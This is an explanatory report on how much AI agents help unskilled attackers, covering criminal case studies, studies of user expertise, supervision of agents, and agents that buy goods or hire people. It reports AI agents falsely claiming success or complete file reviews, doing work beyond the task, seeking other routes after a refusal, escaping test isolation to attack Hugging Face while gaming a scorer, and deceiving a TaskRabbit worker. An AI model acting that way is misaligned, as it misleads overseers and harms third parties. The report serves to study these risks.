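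The mail operator shows how knowledge of a field can make up for weak programming. He often told the agent just to do the work and showed little interest in its code. But when a report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, he knew from experience that this was implausible and told the agent to check. Someone new to mass email would probably have been pleased with the result. His experience had limits, since the system failed a standard email authentication check throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually began restricting his messages. He could see that something was wrong but relied on the agent to fix it, and a large share of the sessions went into fixing problems the agent had caused.

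The security tester's case shows what patience achieves without judgement. When the first passwords failed, he asked for more of the same, and the agent tried 1.9 million of them. A more experienced attacker might have abandoned that approach much earlier.

In one case in the study, however, a Chinese-speaking operator supplied only goals, login details and an occasional hint over two very long sessions, in which the agent took more than 4,200 actions. The agent found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account, but it failed when he asked it to take full control of a server. Talos does not rate this operator's skill, so he may have been an expert using the agent to save time.

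Another operator, a Turkish speaker, did make money. He secretly ran cryptocurrency mining software on other people's computers, up to 582 at a time, and records show payments to his account. Mining is an unusually easy way to profit from access because the operator doesn't have to find a buyer or negotiate with a victim. However, Talos could not connect AI to the creation of the mining software, so the case offers little evidence about what an agent adds.

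Novices may also need to understand a flaw to earn money from it legally. Talos saw unskilled people use agents to find flaws and submit reports to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Talos expects such reports to be worth little, partly because the person who submits one can't answer the company's questions about it unless the agent can.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about skill. Everyone in it had exposed their own logs, so it leaves out careful attackers, who may be more skilled or may simply have better habits. Talos also judged each operator's skill from the same files that showed the results. It called one operator a novice-to-intermediate developer partly because the code contained duplicated sections and features that did not work. If poor output counts as a sign of low skill, low skill will always seem to lead to poor output. An independent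 measure of skill, such as what the same people could do before they had AI, would make the comparison stronger.

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different evidence, including more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They find that AI coding tools mostly help people who are already skilled, and that low-skilled people get little from them compared with the ready-made scripts they already use. A novice criminal in 2026 can download a script or rent an attack as a service, so an agent gives him uplift only if it does better than those. Forum posts may lag behind practice, though, and the most complete delegation would leave the fewest posts, because a person who hands the job to an agent has less reason to ask strangers for help. The paper also dates from March 2026, and Hughes and colleagues describe their findings as early.

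Anthropic's threat report claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and it describes an activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations alone. This seems to contradict both studies, but Anthropic is comparing one person who has an agent with the teams that such campaigns used to need, whereas Talos is comparing weak and strong operators who all have AI. An agent could let one person do the work of a team and still help a skilled person much more than it helps a novice. Anthropic also found that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them, and that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step.

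### Expertise in 400,000 ordinary sessions

Records of ordinary work include failures, which most records of attacks leave out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

The researchers had a model read each session transcript for them. It listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

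These figures describe what people did, which may be more than they had to do. A user who told the agent which approach to take might have got the same result by letting it choose, as the OALABS attacker usually did. To find out how much of the planning was necessary, researchers would have to compare people who plan with people who don't on the same tasks.

Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to check, and which of the two more often corrected the other. The rating reflects expertise in the task, regardless of the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice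 when it gets a case wrong.

Success had two main definitions. Under the first, a model judged from the transcript that the person had at least partly done what they set out to do. The second, verified success, required full success and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the request, or the user saying it had worked. The comparisons below are between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

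| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

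People with a working grasp of the task succeed about twice as often as novices by the strict measure, but only about 1.2 times as often by the looser one, because most novices get at least part of what they want. By both measures, success rises most between novice and intermediate, and little more between intermediate and expert.

The figures on troubled sessions are the most direct evidence on judgement when an attempt fails. A session was in trouble if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, and it counted as abandoned if it failed without producing a line of code. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, about three times the rate of anyone else. The share of all their sessions that they abandoned was smaller.

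Formal training in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group.

The expertise ratings have the same weakness as Talos's, because the model rated the user from the same session whose outcome the ratings are then used to explain. If a task goes smoothly, the agent has little reason to correct the user, who may then look more expert. Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, but two tasks of the same kind and value can differ in difficulty, and a user's instructions will look more precise when the task is easy to describe.

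The strict measure may also exaggerate the gap. Experienced people tend to run tests and save their work, which the classifier counts as evidence of success, while a novice might be satisfied with the result and stop without doing either. Anthropic raises a similar possibility about managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation but may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The looser measure is less affected by this problem and shows a smaller gap.

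An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, each additional level of expertise came with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output, or about 40 per cent more actions and 60 per cent more words over the four steps from novice to expert. Most of the raw difference therefore reflects what experts were working on and which models they used, so the raw figures exaggerate experts' advantage in delegating.

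### Why lawful work may not transfer to attacks

The word "novice" means different things in the two settings. An accountant who is a novice at breaking into networks and cannot code could still be an expert user of a coding agent by Anthropic's definition. The closest criminal equivalent is probably someone like Talos's mail operator, who knew his business and left the programming to the agent. A criminal who understands fraud and knows which records are worth stealing might direct an attack competently with no security training, in which case the study's 15 per cent would be too low for him.

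Attackers can also choose their targets. A criminal looking for any vulnerable website can drop any that prove too difficult, whereas someone who needs a particular program for their business must start again or give up if the work fails. Some goals in an attack, such as getting into an account, are also easy to recognise once the agent reaches them, although it is often much harder to tell whether an agent's work is sound.

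Attacks are harder than lawful work in other ways too. A defender may notice an intruder and shut them out before they have made enough attempts to succeed. The agent may refuse to help, leaving the attacker to argue with it or find another model. Attackers may also need to hide who they are, but the study doesn't cover concealment because ordinary users have no need for it. Nor does it measure gain, since Anthropic could not see whether anybody used the finished work.

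The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. The NorForge campaign was of this kind. When agents work unattended for a day at a time, the operator makes few planning decisions after the start, so he must put whatever understanding he has into the first instruction or the software that prepares it.

Finally, people who choose to use Claude Code are probably more comfortable with computers than the general public, even if they are new to a task. The same is likely true of people who attempt attacks with an agent, so the study may describe would-be attackers better than it describes randomly chosen people, though nobody has checked this.

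### How much a working grasp is worth

This evidence can be read either way on whether a novice still needs to understand the task. The OALABS attacker got into at least 14 companies with vague instructions and an old model, and in Anthropic's coding study people outside the software industry did nearly as well as those inside it. But a working grasp of the task still doubles the chance of success, and Talos found that unskilled attackers got poor results.

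Which one matters more depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If a novice succeeds 15 per cent of the time, two independent attempts give a 28 per cent chance of at least one success, which matches the lowest rate for users with a working grasp. Three attempts give a 39 per cent chance, which is higher than an expert's chance with one attempt. An attacker who will accept any victim can try different targets, which makes the attempts close to independent.

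The NorForge campaign gives a rough idea of how much a lack of understanding costs a novice. Its agents got into about 8 per cent of the sites they tried, at an estimated $4 in model fees per site. Suppose this was a novice's success rate and a working understanding would have doubled it. To get 100 victims, the novice would need to try 1,250 sites at a cost of $5,000, and the better-informed attacker 625 sites at $2,500. Understanding would then save $2,500 over the whole campaign, far less than the value of the time it takes to acquire. The fee estimate is shaky and the doubling comes from lawful coding work, but the conclusion would hold even with large errors in both. If the fees were ten times higher, understanding would save $25,000, still a modest sum if each victim is worth anything like what criminals demand. One group in Anthropic's threat report sought at least $1.5 million for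 a single victim's data.

Repeated attempts help less when an attacker wants one particular, well-defended victim, because attempts on the same network are not independent. The AWS attacker noted that one victim's important systems were well protected and offered no way in. An attacker who can't move on to an easier target needs judgement, and the evidence from Talos and AWS suggests that understanding matters in that case.

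Even for an attacker who will accept any victim, the calculation covers only the break-in. It assumes he can sell what he steals and stay out of prison, and extra attempts don't help with either. More victims may make things worse, since each one gives the police another chance to find him and leaves him with more data to sort and sell. In its threat report, Anthropic expects AI to lower the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff largely unchanged, so that attacks on victims who were previously not worth the trouble become profitable. For a novice who doesn't know how to collect the payoff, cheaper attacks mostly mean more stolen data he can't sell.

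The most useful finding for a threat model may be that a little expertise is enough to get most of the benefit. Bruce Schneier's argument about doctors and engineers rests on training that takes years, but the users who doubled their success in Anthropic's coding study needed only a working grasp of the task. Far more people know that much about networks or fraud than are trained attackers, though they are still a small fraction of everyone with an internet connection. Analysts who ask only whether complete beginners can attack a hospital could miss this group, which probably includes the first would-be attackers who could succeed with an agent but not without one.

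## Supervising an agent whose work one cannot check

Understanding a task helps people tell whether an agent has done it. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to put a new photograph on her home page and to back up her customer records every night. She can check the photograph by opening the page. The agent reports that the backup works too, but she may not find out whether it does until she loses the records and tries to restore them.

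Changing the photograph is a self-checking task, meaning that someone can see that it succeeded without understanding how it was done. The backup raises the checking problem, in which the operator has to decide whether to accept work she lacks the knowledge to judge. She could have asked the agent to test the backup by restoring the records to a spare computer, but to think of this she would have needed to know that backups can fail without warning.

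A novice can check the results of some tasks in an attack but not others. They will know if the agent has gotten into an account, but it is much harder to tell whether the victim has noticed the intrusion. In a laboratory, a beginner may have no way of telling whether a sample contains what it should.

### The retry calculation

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts and falsely reports success in 30 per cent of its failures. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 attempts, 40 succeed and 60 fail, and in 18 of the failures the agent reports success anyway. The operator sees 58 reported successes, of which 40 are real, or about 69 per cent. For a success rate s and a false-report rate f:

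chance that a reported success is real = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

A novice who cannot check the work and stops at the first reported success is therefore right about 69 per cent of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't improve those odds, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. If the task is self-checking, she can ignore false reports and try again, and her chance of at least one real success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent.

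The agent does equally good work in both cases. Five attempts produce an average of two real successes and 0.9 false ones, and the novice who can't check the work can't tell them apart. She could use every result and see which ones work, as an attacker with a thousand targets can, but only if a bad result has minor consequences for her.

The gap widens when one piece of unchecked work feeds into the next. If a project has three stages like this and the novice moves on whenever the agent reports success, the chance that all three are sound is about 33 per cent. If the novice can instead see plainly whether each stage has succeeded, and has up to five tries at each, the chance is 78 per cent.

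Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, though. If the agent cannot do a task, none of five tries will succeed, but there is an 83 per cent chance that it will falsely report success at least once. A novice has little basis for knowing which tasks the agent cannot do.

The agent's unreliability therefore protects potential victims more when results are slow, physical or hidden than when the system under attack responds at once. An operator can make five one-hour attempts at a login in an afternoon, but five attempts at a three-week laboratory procedure would take 15 weeks and use up materials each time, and the operator might still need an instrument to tell which attempt had worked. This protection will shrink as agents improve. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with the same rate of false reports, about 97 per cent of the successes it reports are real, so an operator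 can do without checking for many purposes.

### How often agents report success falsely

The invented rate of 30 per cent is lower than some measured rates. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents from eight model families told customers with what the database showed, across 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45 per cent of the failed airline tasks and 48 per cent of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. The rate varied by model, from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning often contained arguments that an action must have worked, with no check that it had.

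In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3 per cent of failures were false successes. Advani cautions that this was one domain with 15 such cases, so other differences between the domains could explain the low rate. In separate tasks using everyday apps, older models such as GPT-4o claimed success in 75.8 per cent of the failures in which they gave an explicit verdict.

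Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. The test was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file.

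The table puts these measured rates into the formula, keeping the agent's success rate at 40 per cent throughout.

| Setting | Failures that look like success | Chance that an apparent success is real |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom service, customer can check | 3% | 96% |
| Invented example | 30% | 69% |
| Airline and retail service | 45–48% | 58–60% |
| Everyday apps, older models | 76% | 47% |
| File review, current models | 80% | 45% |

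In the file review, only 32.1 per cent of runs opened every file, and someone who believed every report that mentioned no gap would have been right 37 per cent of the time.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects Smyth and colleagues had hidden in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32 per cent. However, the researchers chose large, tangled collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 80 per cent is not a general rate for agents.

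### People looking for errors

An operator does not have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each did six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

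Participants readily spotted the visible failures but repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects. Self-described beginners repaired two of 12 (16.7 per cent), intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent, and advanced programmers eight of 14 (57.1 per cent). There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the true gap between them could be much smaller or larger. Even the beginners could read simple code, which many novices cannot.

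How often people already used AI agents had no measurable relationship with whether they caught silent defects. In the William & Mary hacking competition, however, participants with more AI experience did much better. Hacking challenges show participants whether they have succeeded, so skill in directing an agent may help a lot with them, while finding a silent mistake takes some knowledge of the subject. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies were small and used different tasks.

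The participants who missed defects had usually tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases a participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant did not understand it.

One task concerned a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge and an equal refund together would have revealed the error, because the balance should be zero. Participants repaired 75 per cent of the defects in this task, compared with 8 per cent in the hardest one. A shop owner who could not program might well have thought of the refund test, because knowing what a right answer looks like can take far less learning than producing one. The criminal mail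 operator in the Cisco Talos study similarly recognised an implausible delivery report.

Participants were usually confident even when they missed a silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of such cases. They repaired 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first-round results, although practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a while. They repaired half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. There were only six people in the second group.

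Better displays of the agent's work have not solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, though all the participants were familiar with agents. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, and a participant believed it, though the cart held only two.

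Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. An orderly list of steps may therefore reassure a novice without helping them find the mistake.

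*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes a test in which Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, supervised a coding agent working on biological data. The agent found and corrected a fault in the data, but after a restart it prepared the data again without the correction. She did not notice, and about eight hours of computing were wasted. This is a single case, and a biologist in a hurry could also have missed the error.

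Physical work makes supervision harder, and some novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models followed the models' wrong advice. Even a visible failure helps only people who can respond to it. In Anthropic's coding study, when a session ran into trouble, novices were about three times as likely as other users to abandon it.

### What people worry about when they delegate

People with little experience of agents worry about what they hand over, but hidden errors may not be their main worry. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students knew chatbots well but had delegated little to agents. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

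| Task | Trust in the agent | Wish for it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first, although most thought the text was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", dissatisfaction with an agent for doing something its user had not authorised, even if it did it well. Picking the wrong version of an assignment could have harmed a student more than an awkward email, but there the agent only gave advice, which the student could still check.

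The email was the only task in which the agent took an action that was visible to someone else and irreversible, and the researchers accept that they cannot tell which feature mattered most. The students' caution depended on what they could see the agent do, so a backup that failed silently would not alarm them in the same way.

Experienced users are also concerned about failures they might not notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out delegated work as its user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 categories and showed examples to 73 frequent users of agents, who each rated five categories for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally thought the most serious categories were the hardest to notice,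 including agents bypassing security controls or claiming to have done things they hadn't.

Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern. People who had not experienced a failure rated it as more serious and harder to notice than those who had, so a rare failure could score high on both measures without being especially well hidden. The survey also measures how noticeable people expect a failure to be, and someone who missed a failure when it happened would report never having experienced it.

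### Approving steps one does not understand

Many agents ask for permission before taking certain actions, but this works as a check only if the operator can judge the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most agents in commercial use show the raw command, which technical users can judge but non-technical users typically can't. Even a programmer may not know what a short command will do if it starts a longer script.

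The number of approval requests is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of the 80, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Security researchers call the tendency to stop reading such requests approval fatigue.

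A record of someone approving every request is weak evidence that they trust or understand the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A novice might also approve a request simply because they don't know what to do instead.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents throughout the job, setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. A novice can take the same steps, but setting useful limits requires some idea of what might go wrong, and reviewing a plan requires some idea of a better one.

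Supervision by ordinary people sometimes helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies websites designed to trick visitors, for example with hidden terms or unwanted default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. But they sometimes avoided a trick without identifying it, and they paid less attention to the rest of the page because they were following the agent's path.

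Approval requests and other safeguards that depend on the user's judgement protect honest users from accidents, but they do little to protect an attacker's victims, because the attacker has no reason to refuse a harmful step.

### Agents that check each other

A novice who cannot judge an agent's work could perhaps have another agent check it. In the invented example, the operator sees 40 real successes and 18 false ones per 100 attempts. A checker that caught 72 per cent of the false ones and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the real ones would raise the share of accepted results that are real from 69 to about 88 per cent. The checker might cost a few cents to run, and the operator would need no more knowledge.

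The evidence on AI checkers is discouraging so far. Advani asked five language models to judge from records of the customer-service conversations whether the agent had completed the task. A common score for such judges is how reliably they rank a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with a full description of the correct result. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as proof of success. When allowed to flag a tenth of the conversations for review, the best judge caught 13 per cent of the false successes. In the invented example, that would raise the share of reported successes that are real from 69 per cent to only about 72, even if the judge never rejected a real success.

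These judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models, so newer ones may do better. But the file-review test included current models, and other agents were of limited help there too. When Smyth and colleagues required an agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file. But 83 to 100 per cent of the remaining incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

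A simple statistical program did much better than the judges. It learned from examples which word patterns accompany false successes, and at the same flagging rate it caught 72 per cent of them. But someone first had to label the examples correctly, and the program's accuracy fell sharply when Advani moved it from airline to retail conversations. A person still had to review what it flagged, since half of its flags were false alarms.

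A checker may need access to the facts more than it needs intelligence. False success was rare in the telecom tasks, where the customer could see the result, although something else about those tasks may explain it. A second agent could test a backup by restoring it, without relying on the first agent's claims. Tests like this are often easy to run in computer work, so agents may replace experts as checkers there fairly soon. But checking whether an intruder has gone unnoticed would require information that only the defender has, and checking a laboratory result requires someone to make a measurement.

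Experts can share such tests just as they can share a configured agent. A good test makes a task self-checking without the novice having to learn anything, but a novice would have trouble recognising a bad test.

### Harm the operator never intended

An agent that nobody effectively supervises can also do more than its operator wanted. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified in the Reddit posts, 7.5 per cent involved work outside the task and 4.2 per cent involved the agent taking a consequential action without asking. People post about unusual and annoying events, so these figures do not show how often agents behave this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. When a user refuses one action, an agent may also look for another way to reach the same goal.

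In lawful work, an unchecked agent might delete a folder. In an attack, someone who only wants a company's customer records could end up destroying the database that holds them, or disrupting another organisation that shares the same servers. An expert would be more likely to foresee this and forbid it, while a novice may not know that the systems are connected. Routine tests have shown agents acting on shared or live systems almost as readily as on contained ones.

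Rare accidents become likely in a large campaign. The NorForge operator's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. If one attempt in 200 caused serious damage that the operator had not asked for, there would be about six such incidents. That rate is invented, and the real one could be far lower, since most failed attempts probably do nothing. Accidental damage can also expose an attack early, which helps the victim and makes the operator easier to find. But a threat model misses accidental harm if it estimates damage only from what attackers want, or if it leaves out hobbyists because they wouldn't choose to attack a hospital.

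Even expert operators cannot always stop agents from attacking unintended targets. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the program that scored them. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. The people running the test had professional knowledge of AI and security that a novice running a similar number of agents would lack.

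## Agents that buy goods, services and human labour

A software agent cannot sign for a parcel or grow cells in a dish. As long as the operator has to do such steps, the operator's skill matters. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, only about 6 per cent of the novices finished the core tasks. An agent with money could partly make up for an operator's lack of skill by buying a finished product or paying somebody else to do the work.

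Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to have 2,000 leaflets printed and put through letterboxes near her shop. The agent compares printers, opens an account with one, pays a deposit and answers a question about paper. When the leaflets arrive, somebody has to take in the boxes and check the colours. The agent also hires a student to deliver the leaflets, and has to judge whether he delivered them all.

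### Six stages of a purchase

| Stage | What an agent can do | What it needs from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Search, compare prices, ask for quotes | Almost nothing |
| Passing identity checks | Fill in the forms | A person or company to be the customer, and a seller who accepts them |
| Paying | Send the money, if it has access to an account | An operator who funds the account, and a bank that lets the payment through |
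| Corresponding | Write and answer messages, make phone calls | A supplier who replies |
| Taking delivery | Arrange the time and place | Somebody at the address |
| Checking quality | Compare documents and photographs with the order | Somebody who can examine the item, sometimes with an instrument |

An agent can search, pay and correspond with sellers entirely online, but a third party can refuse a transaction at an identity check. Physical goods need someone there in person to receive them and check their quality. If the agent hires a person for this, it has to find, pay and check that person too. Goods that arrive as data, such as computing power, don't need anyone to receive them in person, and the agent can often test them itself.

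### Shops run by agents

Anthropic tested several of these stages in a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The agent was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two companies that sold Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items.

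The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. An operator who relies on an agent to report what a supplier has agreed to might not notice such an error until the delivery fails to arrive.

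The first phase was a weaker test of the agent's correspondence than of its searching, because its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler without telling it. A real wholesaler can ignore a strange message or demand a trade account. Andon Labs staff also restocked the shelves and charged the agent by the hour.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) covers the following months, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most helpful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. The agent could now compare suppliers in a web browser, but Anthropic still gave it no means of paying, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and stepped in when customers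 talked the agent into bad deals.

One of those deals shows that an operator's knowledge can still help. An employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead. The agent and a second agent acting as its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A novice would almost certainly not have known about the law, and neither agent had looked it up.

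Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. When a reporter visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna was handling stock, prices and suppliers while human staff greeted customers and filled the shelves. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also made false statements and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. AI wrote the entry's summary, so its details may be unreliable.

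Andon Market is the best evidence so far that an agent can hire people for physical work, but it is also about the easiest case. The shop is lawful, its owners supplied the money and the premises, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not the agent, formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. An applicant who checked the offer would have found a real company, while a criminal's agent would have to recruit with a fake company or none at all.

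After the first phase, Anthropic pointed out that people who want to finance harmful activities could use an agent's business skills to earn money. It gave no example of anyone doing so, and the shop's poor results at the time made such use unlikely.

### Accounts and computing power

The UK AI Security Institute has tested agents on tasks that include opening accounts, passing the checks that financial companies make on new customers, and buying computing power from a cloud provider. It wanted to know whether an AI model could copy itself across the internet without permission, but the same skills could also help an operator.

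According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded at under 5 per cent of the 11 tasks the institute tracks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. In tests from the third quarter of that year, the highest score for obtaining computing power was 84 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for copying a model onto it.

The institute stresses that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A provider can also close a suspicious account a day after it opens, which a test of opening accounts would not measure. However, the models it tested are now a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks in general.

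These scores matter less for a human operator than for a model acting alone, because the operator can open an account in their own name. An agent that could pass identity checks would mainly help operators who want to stay anonymous. Novices have been bad at this, so they would benefit, but the scores do not show that any novice has benefited in this way.

### Hiring people, from 2023 to 2026

The idea of an AI model hiring a person became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and described some of its pre-release tests. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, had the model message a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and ask for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote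 that it should not reveal that it was. It then made up an excuse, and the worker solved the puzzle.

In the TaskRabbit test, the researchers suggested the site and operated it on the model's behalf, though people often retell the story as an AI hiring a human by itself. The test did show that a model could write a convincing message and deceive a person when that served its task. Newer agents need less help with the steps the researchers handled. In an AI Security Institute evaluation that Carrier Management (2026) covered, an Anthropic agent created false online identities to try to win a person's approval, though the institute found no real-world harm.

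AI agents can now hire people through websites built for that purpose. The best known is RentAHuman, which opened in early February 2026 and lets software post jobs, search for workers and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, 47 through an interface built for AI agents and 52 through a general interface for programs.

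A person can use either connection, so these 99 posts may not all come from agents acting alone. There are signs of automation, though, such as one account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. The count would also miss any posts where a person copied an agent's text into the ordinary web page.

Very little hiring took place. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, because a single post can ask for hundreds of people. The paper gives conflicting figures for filled places, but even the higher one, 295, is only 2.4 per cent of the places offered. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers did a small job as part of an application, sent proof and never heard back. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter similarly earned nothing in two days.

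RentAHuman had grown by the end of May, but agents still accounted for few of the jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 jobs, nearly all from RentAHuman, of which requesters had already cancelled 404. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or a bot, and those came from just 20 displayed names. Two rival sites had one listing in total. On the website of its investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman mentions live projects such as a laundromat managed by AI, but it doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

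A requester who is not present might check physical work by asking for photographs. Of the 779 jobs, 48.5 per cent involved action in the physical world, and requesters wanted photographs as proof in 37.1 per cent. Among jobs labelled as coming from agents or bots, the shares were 75.0 and 56.9 per cent. YeckehZaare treats the comparison as exploratory, partly because research fieldwork made up 42 per cent of the agent group.

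An agent can check some hired work through photographs. The shop owner's agent could ask the student for a picture of each street, which would show that he had been there, though not how many leaflets he had delivered. A photograph of a laboratory product may show only a tube of clear liquid. A novice who hires somebody to make the product therefore has the same problem checking it as one who makes it himself, and the worker may also be incompetent or dishonest.

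### How much misuse there has been

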